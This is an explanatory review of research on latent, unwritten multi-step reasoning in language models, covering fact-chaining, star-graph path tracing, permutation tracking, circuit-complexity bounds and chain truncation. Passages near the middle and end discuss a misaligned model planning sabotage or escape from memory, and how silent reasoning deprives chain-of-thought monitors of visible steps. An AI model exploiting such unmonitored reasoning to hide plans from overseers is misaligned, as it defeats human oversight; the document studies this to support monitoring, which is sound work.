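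Greenblatt also tested models on sums of up to ten facts. They did better on these than on chains with the same number of lookups, though by less than he had expected, and filler again helped substantially. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers were often close. On sums of six facts, 75% of its answers were within ten of the correct total, although the median total was 288, or about 48 per fact. Missing one fact entirely would usually have caused a larger error, so the model probably recalled all six at least roughly in most cases. This partial success is not reflected in a count of exact answers. Its answers also tended to be too low, especially on sums of three and four facts, and Greenblatt suggested that it may sometimes skip a number.

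### Leo Gao's forecasts

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned this into questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. One of them, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, had a 2026 deadline and involved adding one element's atomic number to one mathematician's age at death.

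The rules nearly defined a no-CoT answer. A model could restate the question in its reply, but writing the two numbers as a sum counted as reasoning. The rules also prohibited training the model on questions that combine unrelated facts or showing it examples of them in the prompt. The answer had to appear at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most probable next token. Gao also asked people not to post the answer, in case later models learned it from the page.

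Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. Opus 4.5 did so without examples or repeats, so its success seems to meet the rules. Greenblatt ran it at temperature 1, where answers vary more than at 0, but a model with that record would almost certainly be right at 0 too. Opus 4.5 may have memorized the answer, since the question had been public for three years, but it also got 64.7% of similar sums right without examples or repeats.

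A harder question from Gao asked for the element whose atomic number equals the same mathematician's age at death plus a small, familiar number. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes.

The case for the harder question is weaker. Gemini 3 Pro normally needed examples in the prompt to keep it from reasoning, and Greenblatt accepts that the rules probably forbid them, although he found that a longer prewritten opening for the reply also worked on this question. With his usual prompt, the model always reasoned at temperature 0, so he raised the temperature to 0.3 and drew new replies until the model didn't reason. All eight answers he got this way were correct. The 80% also overstates how well the model does on questions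 of this kind, because the small second number makes this one easier than most, on which the model got 36%. Later models have gone further, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What unrelated hops stand for

A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what danger tests like this are meant to measure, arguing that a model that wanted to sabotage AI research would probably have seen the facts it needed together somewhere in its training data. The reply was that language models had been surprisingly bad at these questions, which might point to a general weakness in what current architectures can do in one pass. The reply added that it was unclear how many hops scheming would correspond to when the relevant information isn't in the prompt.

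The same discussion gave a reason to expect such counts to be too low. A misaligned model's best opportunities for sabotage or escape would probably come when the relevant information isn't in its prompt, so it would have to rely on memory. But the facts it needed would be much more closely associated than an element and an Oscar winner are. If such facts are also easier to combine, a model could plan further on a subject it knows well than its score on unrelated facts suggests. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on more familiar facts, which is some evidence for this, although those facts were easier to recall rather than more closely connected.

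## Following a path through a graph

Scores on chained facts depend partly on how firmly a model has stored each fact. A graph problem removes that influence because the prompt lists every connection the model needs and the labels are arbitrary numbers. Xu and colleagues used graphs in which the designer chooses how many connections separate the question from the answer. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the original version of the task, in which a model had to write out a whole path.

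### A star graph solved by hand

Take a star graph whose central node, the source, is node 50, with three branches of three nodes each:

- 50, 12, 7, 31
- 50, 44, 18, 9
- 50, 26, 3, 60

The prompt gives the graph only as nine connected pairs in random order: 18–9, 26–50, 7–12, 3–60, 50–12, 44–18, 31–7, 3–26 and 50–44. The question then gives the source, 50, and a target at the end of one branch, 9. The model must name the first node on the path from 50 to 9.

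The easiest solution starts at the target, node 9, which appears in only one pair, with 18. The other pair containing 18 links it to 44, and the other pair containing 44 links it to 50, so the answer is 44. Each lookup after the first depends on the previous result. If each node counts as one step, this is a three-step graph, although the second lookup already gives the answer.

Starting from the source is harder because node 50 has three neighbours, and only the far end of each branch shows which neighbour is right. A model could follow all three branches outwards at once, but it would have to keep track of three positions. Going backwards involves no choices, because every node on a branch has exactly one neighbour closer to the source.

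A model that identifies the nodes next to the source but doesn't connect the target to its branch can only guess, and will be right a third of the time. Nodes 12, 44 and 26 each appear in exactly two pairs and all the branches are equally long, so nothing near the source distinguishes the right branch. The labels are random and the pairs are shuffled, so neither the numbers nor their positions help.

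Other graph problems often lack this symmetry. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to decide which of two nodes could be reached from a starting node along one-way links. The wrong node tended to have more incoming links, and the models that answered at once relied heavily on this difference. Their accuracy changed sharply when the researchers redirected one or two irrelevant links to give the right node more incoming links than the wrong one. A correct answer on such a graph doesn't show that the model followed any path.

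The graph also has to be new each time. A model that has memorised a whole graph may also have stored which nodes share a branch, leaving it little to trace. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes models that memorised the connections of one fixed star graph during training and then learned to find paths in it, including paths that were not among their training examples. The paper calls this reasoning in the weights.

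### Latent planning capacity

Guessing is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. To compare the two, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy on graphs with *k* branches into a score they call skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Perfect answers give a skill of 1 and guessing gives about 0. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

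They then ask whether a model's skill could be luck. If the model gets *n* of *N* graphs right, the probability that a guesser would do at least as well is

P = the sum, for *i* from *n* to *N*, of C(*N*, *i*) × (1/*k*)^*i* × (1 − 1/*k*)^(*N* − *i*)

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* graphs out of *N*. They test each path length with two, three, four, five and ten branches. A model has latent planning capacity at that length if P is at most 0.00001 for at least one of the five branch counts. With 100 test graphs, this takes 26 right answers at ten branches and 72 at two.

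A single answer can change a model's step count. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, passed at five steps and failed at six. Its reported skill of 0.17 at six steps and ten branches corresponds to 25 right answers out of 100, one fewer than it needed to pass. It also scored above the guessing rate at the other four branch counts. Across all five, its scores at six steps correspond to about 207 right answers out of 500, compared with an average of 138 for guessing. A test that pooled the branch counts would have given the model a count of six.

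Xu and colleagues leave out branches of two nodes, where the node next to the target is the answer and one lookup is enough. Transformers commonly learn to do this with induction heads, attention components that find an earlier appearance of a token and copy the token beside it. A model could therefore solve every two-node graph by copying, so the counts start at three.

### How far the models got

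Xu and colleagues trained each model afresh for every path length and number of branches, and moved on to longer paths only if it passed the test. They call the longest path a model learned this way its discovery ceiling.

| Model | Preparation | Longest path above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
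| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer had eight layers and trained on 100,000 graphs. It solved three-step graphs perfectly with two to five branches, but with ten branches it didn't even learn to name a neighbour of the source. Qwen 2.5 7B solved the ten-branch graphs perfectly but still got no further than three steps. The larger model therefore helped much more with extra branches than with longer paths.

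The number of nodes doesn't explain the failures either. A graph with two branches of six nodes has 13 nodes, and one with ten branches of three nodes has 31. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o solved the larger graph but did no better than guessing on the smaller one.

Xu and colleagues could prompt GPT-5.4 but not fine-tune it. They turned off its written reasoning and, in the second test, put three solved graphs of the same size before each question. In the other models, fine-tuning always reached at least as many steps as examples in the prompt did, so they treat seven steps as a lower limit on what GPT-5.4 could learn. That figure also depends on the lenient test. With ten branches, the model got about 83% right at five steps and 42% at six, so requiring a 50% success rate would reduce the count to five.

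### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

A model that fails at six steps might have too few layers to trace that far, or it might have enough layers but never have come across the tracing procedure during training. Its score would be the same in either case.

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why training has trouble finding the procedure. The model needs a series of lookups to trace a branch, and each could take many wrong forms, such as finding a node in the list and copying the token three places before it instead of the one beside it. A single wrong lookup sends the trace to an arbitrary node and makes the final answer wrong, so feedback on the answer alone doesn't reward getting four lookups out of five right. If each lookup could take ten forms, training would have to search 1,000 combinations for three steps and a million for six. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the training time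 needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, assuming that one wrong lookup makes the whole answer wrong.

In the researchers' own version of the task, most of the feedback did not help models learn to trace the path. Models had to write the path outwards from the source, and during training they received the correct earlier nodes as they predicted each later one. They learned to look up the neighbour of the previous node, which takes no planning, and chose the first node at random. When the researchers gave a trained model a random neighbour of the source as its first node, it almost always followed that branch to the end, whether or not it led to the target. Models trained to write the same path backwards from the target learned the task, even from scratch.

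The training records of Xu and colleagues fit this account. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which raised its accuracy to the guessing rate. Where it solved the task, its accuracy on new graphs then jumped to nearly 100%. Where it failed, it memorised its training graphs and stayed at the guessing rate on new ones. The larger models learned in the same two stages, and all their failures came in the second.

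Several results suggest that the number of layers was not the limit. The small transformer still could not get past three steps with 16 or 32 layers. Depth also cannot explain some of the larger models' failures. At five steps, Qwen3 32B succeeded with four and five branches but did no better than guessing with two, three or ten. GPT-4o succeeded at five steps with ten branches but failed with four. A model that can trace a five-node branch among ten has enough layers to trace one among four, so whether training found the procedure seems to depend partly on luck.

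Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found the same uneven results across repeated training runs. With one change to the training, only 3 of 20 runs learned the original task, and Frydenlund warns that someone who tried just a few runs could easily see nothing but failures.

The clearest evidence comes from testing models on longer paths than they trained on. Xu and colleagues took the version of each model trained on the hardest graphs it had mastered and tested it, without further training, on paths of three to ten steps. Each model was nearly perfect on paths up to its training length, and most stayed above chance on somewhat longer ones. The generalisation ceiling, the longest path on which a learned strategy still beats guessing, was eight steps, although one passage in the paper implies nine for GPT-4o. Models with a discovery ceiling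 of five steps therefore already had enough layers to beat chance at eight.

On longer paths, some models scored well below the guessing rate because they named nodes that were not next to the source. Many of these nodes lay on the correct branch, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, naming such a node accounted for 95% of all errors. The model had found the right branch but stopped too early in tracing back from the target. On a branch of four nodes, for example, a model that always takes two moves back from the target will name the second node instead of the first. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how far a model can carry out a strategy. It could also come from training on a single length, which never required the model to take a different number of moves. In that case, the layers may allow more than eight.

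The small transformer's attention shows its strategy. When it solved graphs with three or more branches, the position that produces the answer attended mostly to pairs on the path between target and source, with earlier layers attending to the target and later ones closer to the source. When it failed on such graphs, attention was spread evenly over all the branches. With two branches, attention was even whether or not the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that in this case the model can follow one branch outwards and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the target.

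Writing the steps out made the task easy. Xu and colleagues trained models to list the nodes from the target back to the answer, and the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates. They were nearly perfect at twenty steps, the longest path tried, which shows that long star graphs are not hard in themselves. But each written node provides its own feedback in training and also gives the model another forward pass, so this result is weaker evidence about layers than the extension from five to eight.

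In a further experiment, the researchers kept the feedback but removed the extra passes. They first trained the small transformer to write the full path, then deleted written nodes from its training examples one at a time until only the answer remained. With two branches, the same architecture could now solve six steps in a single pass, twice its earlier maximum. It failed at seven, and with three or more branches it did not improve beyond three steps, so the model's size may have become the limit here.

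### Ceilings that move with the training

Much smaller changes also make longer paths learnable. In Frydenlund's experiments, eight-layer transformers trained in the usual way failed even with two branches of four nodes, like the small transformer of Xu and colleagues. They could learn the task when the training graphs varied in length, or when the question sometimes named a node partway along the branch instead of its end. Hiding some of the correct earlier nodes from the model during training also worked.

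Frydenlund argues that these changes work because each lets the model practise part of the problem. Tracing two steps is the first part of tracing three, so a model that has learned the shorter trace needs to add only one lookup instead of searching through a million combinations. In an *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan likewise predicts that models will solve the task when the training data mixes path lengths, and adds that they need some form of stepwise feedback. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024), small transformers trained on other graphs with up to 12 steps also solved problems with 13 and 14.

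Two more papers changed what the model had to predict. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers learned the star task perfectly when training scored their predictions of the graph description as well as the path, though this took a great deal of training data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, and these models solved close to 100% of the star graphs at every size tried. In both papers the model writes out the path, but it still has to find the first node through an unwritten search. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that models trained differently on the star-graph task solved at least five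 times as many steps as models given ordinary fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues also used different amounts of training data, fine-tuning GPT-4o on only 100 graphs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 2,000, and the smaller Qwen models on 10,000. They accept that more data might let the models handle more steps, but they doubt it, because the models went from perfect scores to guessing when one step was added.

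Training on easier examples first doesn't always help. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained models to answer questions about which nodes in a graph can be reached from others. Models that answered immediately were right 48.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training on easy graphs before hard ones left accuracy at 49.0%. Even models trained to write out the shortest path reached only 63.5%, so something besides the number of silent steps made the task difficult. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many steps a single pass can do.

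Frydenlund's own methods also stopped working as the graphs grew longer or wider. A model's success in one setting doesn't establish the limit of what it can learn. The length at which these small models fail could again be due to either their training or their number of layers.

Researchers also disagree about what the star graph can show about other kinds of planning. Xu and colleagues treat it as an easy case, since it has no misleading cues and only requires a model to repeat one lookup. They argue that models that can't discover the strategy here may have to write down their reasoning on complex tasks. Frydenlund argues that the task's simplicity makes it hard, because a model has only one decision to learn from and, when all the branches have the same length, no shorter version to practise on. Frydenlund therefore expects this difficulty to be much smaller in more complex tasks and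 advises against using the star graph to represent planning in general.

The disagreement depends on what ordinary training contains. Text about planning a journey or debugging a program includes short problems as well as long ones, often with intermediate results written down. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may offer such help. If they do, a model could learn to take more silent steps on a familiar kind of problem than its discovery ceiling on star graphs suggests.

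## When steps can be done in parallel

Written solutions to chained facts and star graphs proceed one lookup at a time. For many problems, a model that answers at once doesn't have to do the same lookups in the same order, because a long series of written steps may have a parallel solution that takes only a few rounds. Small transformers trained on such problems often find one.

### Eight shuffles in three rounds

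Three objects start in a row in the order A, B, C. A shuffle rearranges them, and its three digits give the new places of the objects that were first, second and third. The shuffle 231, for example, moves the first object to second place, the second to third and the third to first. Eight shuffles rearrange the row in this order: 213, 132, 321, 231, 312, 213, 132 and 231.

The usual written solution gives the arrangement after each shuffle: BAC, BCA, ACB, BAC, ACB, CAB, CBA, ACB. Each of the eight steps starts from the arrangement before it.

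One can also combine neighbouring shuffles before applying them to anything. The first shuffle, 213, moves the first object to second place, and 132 then moves it to third. Tracking the other two objects in the same way gives the single shuffle 312 for the pair. This holds for any starting arrangement, so one person can combine the last two shuffles while another is still working on the first two.

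| Stage | Shuffles that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | 213, 132, 321, 231, 312, 213, 132, 231 |
| After round 1 | 312, 132, 321, 213 |
| After round 2 | 213, 312 |
| After round 3 | 132 |

The shuffle 132 turns ABC into ACB, the same result as before. Pairing takes seven combinations, almost as much work as the eight written steps, but they can be done in only three rounds, one after another.

Pairing works whenever an operation is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result, so (ab)(cd) = ((ab)c)d. Each round halves the number of items, so *n* items take log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. Combining a hundred shuffles takes 7 rounds, a thousand takes 10 and a million takes 20.

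Applying one function after another is always associative, but not every sequential computation can shrink this much, because the combined step can become too large. Two shuffles of three objects always combine into one of the same six possible shuffles, so the result is no harder to store than the originals. If each step instead squares a number and adds a new constant, combining two steps gives a formula with a fourth power. Combining thirty gives one with a power above a billion, so doing the steps in order is much easier.

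Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved a general version of the rule for automata, machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states and may change state with each input. The combined effect of any run of inputs can be written as a list that gives the final state for each possible starting state. A transformer can combine these lists in pairs, so the number of layers it needs to follow *T* inputs grows only in proportion to log *T*. The layers must be wide enough to hold the lists. With three objects a list has six entries, but for a machine with 100 independent switches it would have 2¹⁰⁰, more than any model could hold.

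A model can simulate some automata without more layers as the input grows. For example, a light starts off and receives 100 signals, each of which either flips the switch or does nothing. To tell whether the light ends up on, the model can count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Attention can sum over all earlier positions in one layer, and the feed-forward network can do the check. Writing out the light's state after every signal would take 100 steps.

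### Pointers in the prompt and facts in the weights

Although each lookup in a chain depends on the one before it, the chain can be followed in fewer rounds than it has lookups if the prompt contains the whole table, because every row can do its own lookup at the same time. Suppose A points to C, C to F, F to B and B to E. In the first round, row A looks up where C points and gets F, while row F looks up where B points and gets E. Both rows now hold the entry two moves ahead. In the second round, row A looks up row F and gets E, which is four moves from A. In a longer chain, a third round would reach eight moves.

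In an ordinary language model, attention can use only earlier tokens, so a row of the table can't look up a row below it. If the table is repeated, every row in the second copy can look up any row in the first, which allows one full round of doubling. Opus 4.5 may have done this with Greenblatt's repeated lookup tables.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task that avoids this handicap because every pointer leads backwards. In the first hop, the model finds the most recent earlier copy of the last letter in a string and reads the letter after it. The next hop starts from the letter it has just read. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, and the *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so the answer is *b* after one hop and *c* after two.

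They proved that a transformer can follow *k* hops with log₂ *k* + 2 layers, rounding the logarithm down. They then trained models with between 500,000 and 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters, with the number of hops varying at random from 0 to 16. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the ones in the proof. A one-layer model that writes its steps out needs at least *k* written tokens, unless it is very wide. The six-layer models therefore replaced 16 written steps, and each added layer doubled the number replaced.

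Facts stored in the weights are different because they have no positions of their own in the prompt where separate lookups could run. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people with 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The questions chained two, three or four relations. To see where a four-hop model did each lookup, they replaced its internal state at the last position, one layer at a time, with the state from a question that had a different intermediate person. They found that this model did its hops one after another. Changing the first intermediate person had the largest effect in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people mattered in later layers still.

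Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, assuming that the name in the question doesn't affect where the model directs its attention. A model that combined the relations in advance would have to store an outcome for every person the question might name. But the minimum number of layers they proved is the number of hops divided by eight times the product of the model's numerical precision, width and number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2, that divisor is about a million, so the theorem requires only a tiny fraction of a layer for four hops. The layer-by-layer measurements are much stronger evidence for serial lookup than the theorem.

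The amount of training data was the more immediate limit. The models learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples, but they needed ten times as many for three hops and a hundred times as many for four. Training on shorter chains before longer ones reduced the number needed for four hops to five times the two-hop number.

### What trained models learn to do

A proof that a parallel solution exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds one for 19 automata, including one that tracks the shuffling of five objects. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to predict the state after every input in random sequences of 100 inputs. The training data included at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so memorising them would not have helped. For every automaton, at least one model exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences,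 and the more complex automata needed more layers. Each result is the best of 20 runs, and accuracy often jumped or fell during training.

These parallel solutions proved fragile. On the light-switch problem, accuracy dropped when the test sequences contained more or fewer flips than was usual in training. That fits a model that counts the flips and has learned which totals are odd, but can't handle unfamiliar totals. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which read the input in order and update a stored state at each token, made no such errors. Transformers also avoided them when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out the state after each input and to attend mainly to recent tokens.

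In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated which method a trained model uses. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, and fine-tuned existing language models, mostly Pythia-160M, to give the arrangement after every shuffle. They compared each trained model with four possible methods: one shuffle per layer, all shuffles at once, pairing, and a mixture that starts from a simple count.

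The mixture uses the fact that any shuffle is made up of swaps. A model adds up the swaps to find whether the total is even or odd, which rules out half of the arrangements. It then uses pairing to find the right one among the rest.

In one test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the current arrangement from the internal states at each layer. The number of shuffles covered should rise by one with each layer if a model applies one shuffle per layer, but double with each layer if it uses pairing. In the other test, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence and restored the original internal states for part of the input, to see which positions still mattered at each layer. The results of both tests fit pairing in some models and the mixture in others. Neither test showed signs of step-by-step tracking or of a method that did everything at once.

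Those tests can reveal signs that a model must show if it uses a given method, but the signs don't prove that it uses that method exactly. Success on 100 shuffles does rule out one shuffle per layer, because Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. Pairing needs 7 rounds, compared with 100 steps in the written solution.

The method a model learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training data. Models that learned pure pairing were generally more accurate on longer sequences. In both groups, accuracy was near perfect up to about the training length and then fell steeply. A count of 100 replaced steps may therefore reflect the length of the training examples as much as what the layers allow.

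Graph search can also be done in parallel. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the model receives a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how many steps ahead the model has to search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. They generated 883 million training examples with up to 41 nodes, designed so that simple cues, such as the number of links at a node, did not reveal the answer. The model had six layers and, unlike an ordinary language model, could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

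Saparov and colleagues then studied how the model handled 2,000 test graphs by changing individual attention weights and inputs and recording which changes mattered. They found that on nearly all the graphs, the model searched from every node at once. Suppose node 1 links to node 3 and node 3 links to node 5. The model's internal state at node 1 records that node 3 is reachable, and its state at node 3 records that node 5 is reachable. The next layer merges the two records, so the state at node 1 now includes node 5 as well. Each merge can double the number of nodes covered, which would allow six layers to cover 64. They found no sign of this method in an untrained model.

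The trained model didn't always merge the largest sets available. It had more layers than its training problems required, so training didn't push it to use each merge fully. Saparov and colleagues think this explains why the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 got no further than 14, well short of what six layers could in principle do.

Learning the method also became harder as the graphs grew. With eight layers and 14 training runs for each graph size, almost no run succeeded on the largest graphs. Making the model bigger didn't help. When the model wrote out its search step by step, it needed fewer layers but still struggled with large graphs.

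The choice of training graphs can determine whether a model learns to search at all. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can tell whether two nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^*L* links across, or 81 for four layers. A model trained on graphs within that range learns the exact method. If most training graphs exceed that range, the model learns to judge by the number of links at each node, much like the models in Cheng and Zhang's experiments. Restricting the training graphs to the model's range also worked for standard transformers.

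Current large models do poorly on long sequences that require tracking values through successive changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a program changes the values of several variables and the model must give the final values. In the easier versions, each change sets a variable to a stated value. A written solution could list the values after every change, but the model only needs to find the last change to each variable. Harder versions add to a variable's current value or swap the values of two variables.

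Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the easier versions, but their accuracy on the harder ones fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, didn't fully learn the swapping version even at those lengths, although 256 changes take only eight rounds of pairing. Li, Guo and Andreas succeeded with a smaller model on similar problems, perhaps because they gave it feedback after every shuffle.

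### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory sorts problems by the circuits, or networks of simple logic gates, that can solve them. Two of these classes, AC⁰ and TC⁰, contain problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ circuits can also use gates that take a majority vote of their inputs, which lets them count.

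Li and colleagues (2024) proved that, without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of digits in its arithmetic can solve only AC⁰ problems. Such a model can't tell whether a very long row of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones. If the number of digits can grow slowly with the length of the input, the limit becomes TC⁰ and the light-switch method works again.

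With *T* written steps, the same small model can carry out any circuit of *T* gates. Each written token gives the value of one gate. To compute the next gate, attention fetches its two input values from the text, and the feed-forward network combines them. Writing only about log *n* steps for an input of length *n* adds no computational power, because a fixed-depth circuit can try every text of that length in parallel and keep the consistent one.

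A fixed stack of layers can in principle work out the result of any number of shuffles of three objects without written steps. For five objects, Li and colleagues proved that if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, no fixed stack can do this. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller, though nobody has proved it. With one written step per shuffle, a fixed stack can do it.

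This doesn't conflict with the models that tracked 100 shuffles of five objects. The theorem keeps the number of layers fixed while the sequence grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out success at lengths that people use. If each layer completed one round of pairing, 50 layers would cover 2⁵⁰ shuffles, far more than any prompt could hold. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models without written steps mostly scored about 20% on this task, the score expected from guessing one digit out of five. Li and colleagues wrote each shuffle as five separate numbers, and Liu and colleagues reported the best of 20 runs, so the difference in results may come from the set-up and the training.

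*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written reasoning steps with silent ones. It represents a problem as a graph in which each node is a small calculation and each link passes a result from one node to another. Written reasoning can work through the graph one node at a time, so the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the graph. A looped transformer can compute all the nodes at the same depth together, so the number of loops it needs grows only with the depth. However, the model must be larger because it has to hold many results at once.

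They trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The table gives their accuracy at the numbers of loops and written steps where the contrast is clearest.

| Task | Looped model | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 elements of a group | 4 loops: 0.8%; 6 loops: 100% | 16 steps: 0.8%; 32 steps: 100% |
| Whether two nodes in a graph connect | 4 loops: 95.8%; 6 loops: 99.0% | 32 steps: 88.2%; 64 steps: 100% |
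| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 2 loops: 43.7%; 4 loops: 99.4% | 32 steps: 48.2%; 64 steps: 82.5% |
| Edit distance between two strings | 6 loops: 86.2%; 8 loops: 90.7% | 32 steps: 87.5%; 64 steps: 94.8% |

Combining 64 elements is the shuffle problem again, and log₂ 64 is 6. The looped model succeeded with six loops and scored no better than guessing with four. Written reasoning scored one point higher on graph connectivity and about four points higher on edit distance, the smallest total weight of edits that turns one string into another, but it took 64 steps on each task.

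Xu and Sato also found that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, written reasoning can handle some counting problems that silent reasoning of any reasonable length cannot. When a model writes a token, it can choose at random among likely options, which lets it estimate quantities by sampling, such as how many solutions a logical formula has. A looped model's silent steps involve no randomness.

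### From replaced steps to serial steps

These results show that an answer can replace *n* written steps without the model performing *n* serial steps. The fine-tuned Pythia models replaced 100 written steps with a method that needs about seven rounds, and in some problems in the variable tests, a single lookup replaces any number of steps. The same applies on a small scale to Greenblatt's sums of recalled facts, since the model can recall the facts in parallel.

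For other tasks, if the problems are new to the model and each step scrambles its input so thoroughly that combining steps produces something unmanageable, it is reasonable to infer that a model that answers at once has probably done most of the steps in order. Repeated squaring with large numbers is thought to be such a task, but the inference still depends on there being no faster method, which nobody has proved. It fails with small numbers, because a model can store a table of results.

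A model's architecture also limits how many steps it can do one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models and published a program that does the same for other networks. If the number of steps a model replaces exceeds the bound for its architecture, some of those steps must have run in parallel. A number below the bound doesn't show whether any steps ran in parallel, since the model may have used only a few of its layers.

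How the steps were arranged may not matter to a monitor that can read only the model's output. If a model that once needed thirty lines of working now answers immediately, the monitor has lost thirty lines in which a harmful plan might have shown up, whether the model did that work in thirty steps in sequence or in five rounds of parallel steps. For this purpose, the number of replaced steps is the right figure on the task that was measured.

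The number of written steps a model can replace is a poor guide to its performance on tasks that nobody has measured, which are usually the ones a monitor worries about. A model that silently tracks 100 shuffles might fail at a ten-step plan in which each decision depends on how other people reacted to the last one. The model can't combine the steps of such a plan in pairs ahead of time unless it prepares for every possible reaction, and the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. To judge whether the skill would carry over, the monitor also needs an estimate of the serial work.

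The argument about missing lines also depends on the remaining lines being readable. Sheffield and colleagues want to limit opaque serial depth to keep chains of thought legible and faithful to the model's actual reasoning. They note that a model could keep writing tokens that began as natural language but are no longer legible or faithful. One remedy they discuss is to count a written token as a break in the hidden computation only if the text still looks like legible language. Developers would then have a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful or make a loss of faithfulness harder to detect. Sheffield and colleagues are unsure whether the change would be worth it. If models drift away from ordinary language mostly by accident, a little training pressure might keep the text readable with little harm.

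## Removing written steps and seeing whether the answer survives

In the star graph and shuffle tasks, researchers defined the steps in advance. For an ordinary problem, they can let a model write its own chain of thought, remove part of it and check whether the answer is still right. The number of steps they can remove while the answer stays right is roughly the number that silent reasoning can replace.

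### Cutting a chain short

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed written steps from the reasoning of three open-weight models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models solved 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and the researchers counted each sentence of reasoning as one step. They kept only the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the sentences, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and made the model give a number immediately. If a model wrote 20 sentences and still answers correctly without the last six, its immediate answer has replaced six written steps.

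The answer may already be in the sentences that remain, because models often state a result and then go on checking it. The researchers therefore recorded two shares at each cut. One is *a*, the share of problems the model answered correctly, and the other is *g*, the share of those correct answers that already appeared in the visible text. Their latent reasoning score is the average over all the cuts of

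*a* × (1 − *g*)

If a model gets 70% of problems right at the halfway cut, and the answer was already visible in 20% of those cases, that cut contributes 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56.

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. With all the reasoning removed, it solved about a fifth of the problems at the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. On problems from the AIME, a much harder American competition, its English score fell to 0.06.

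The results of Liu, Zhao and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the written chain mainly reveals an answer the model has already computed. Accuracy rose steadily as more sentences became visible, and those sentences contain intermediate results even when they don't contain the answer. A model that answers correctly from half a chain can do the remaining steps silently, but it may have needed the first half. Only the fifth of problems solved without any text show that the model could do all the steps silently.

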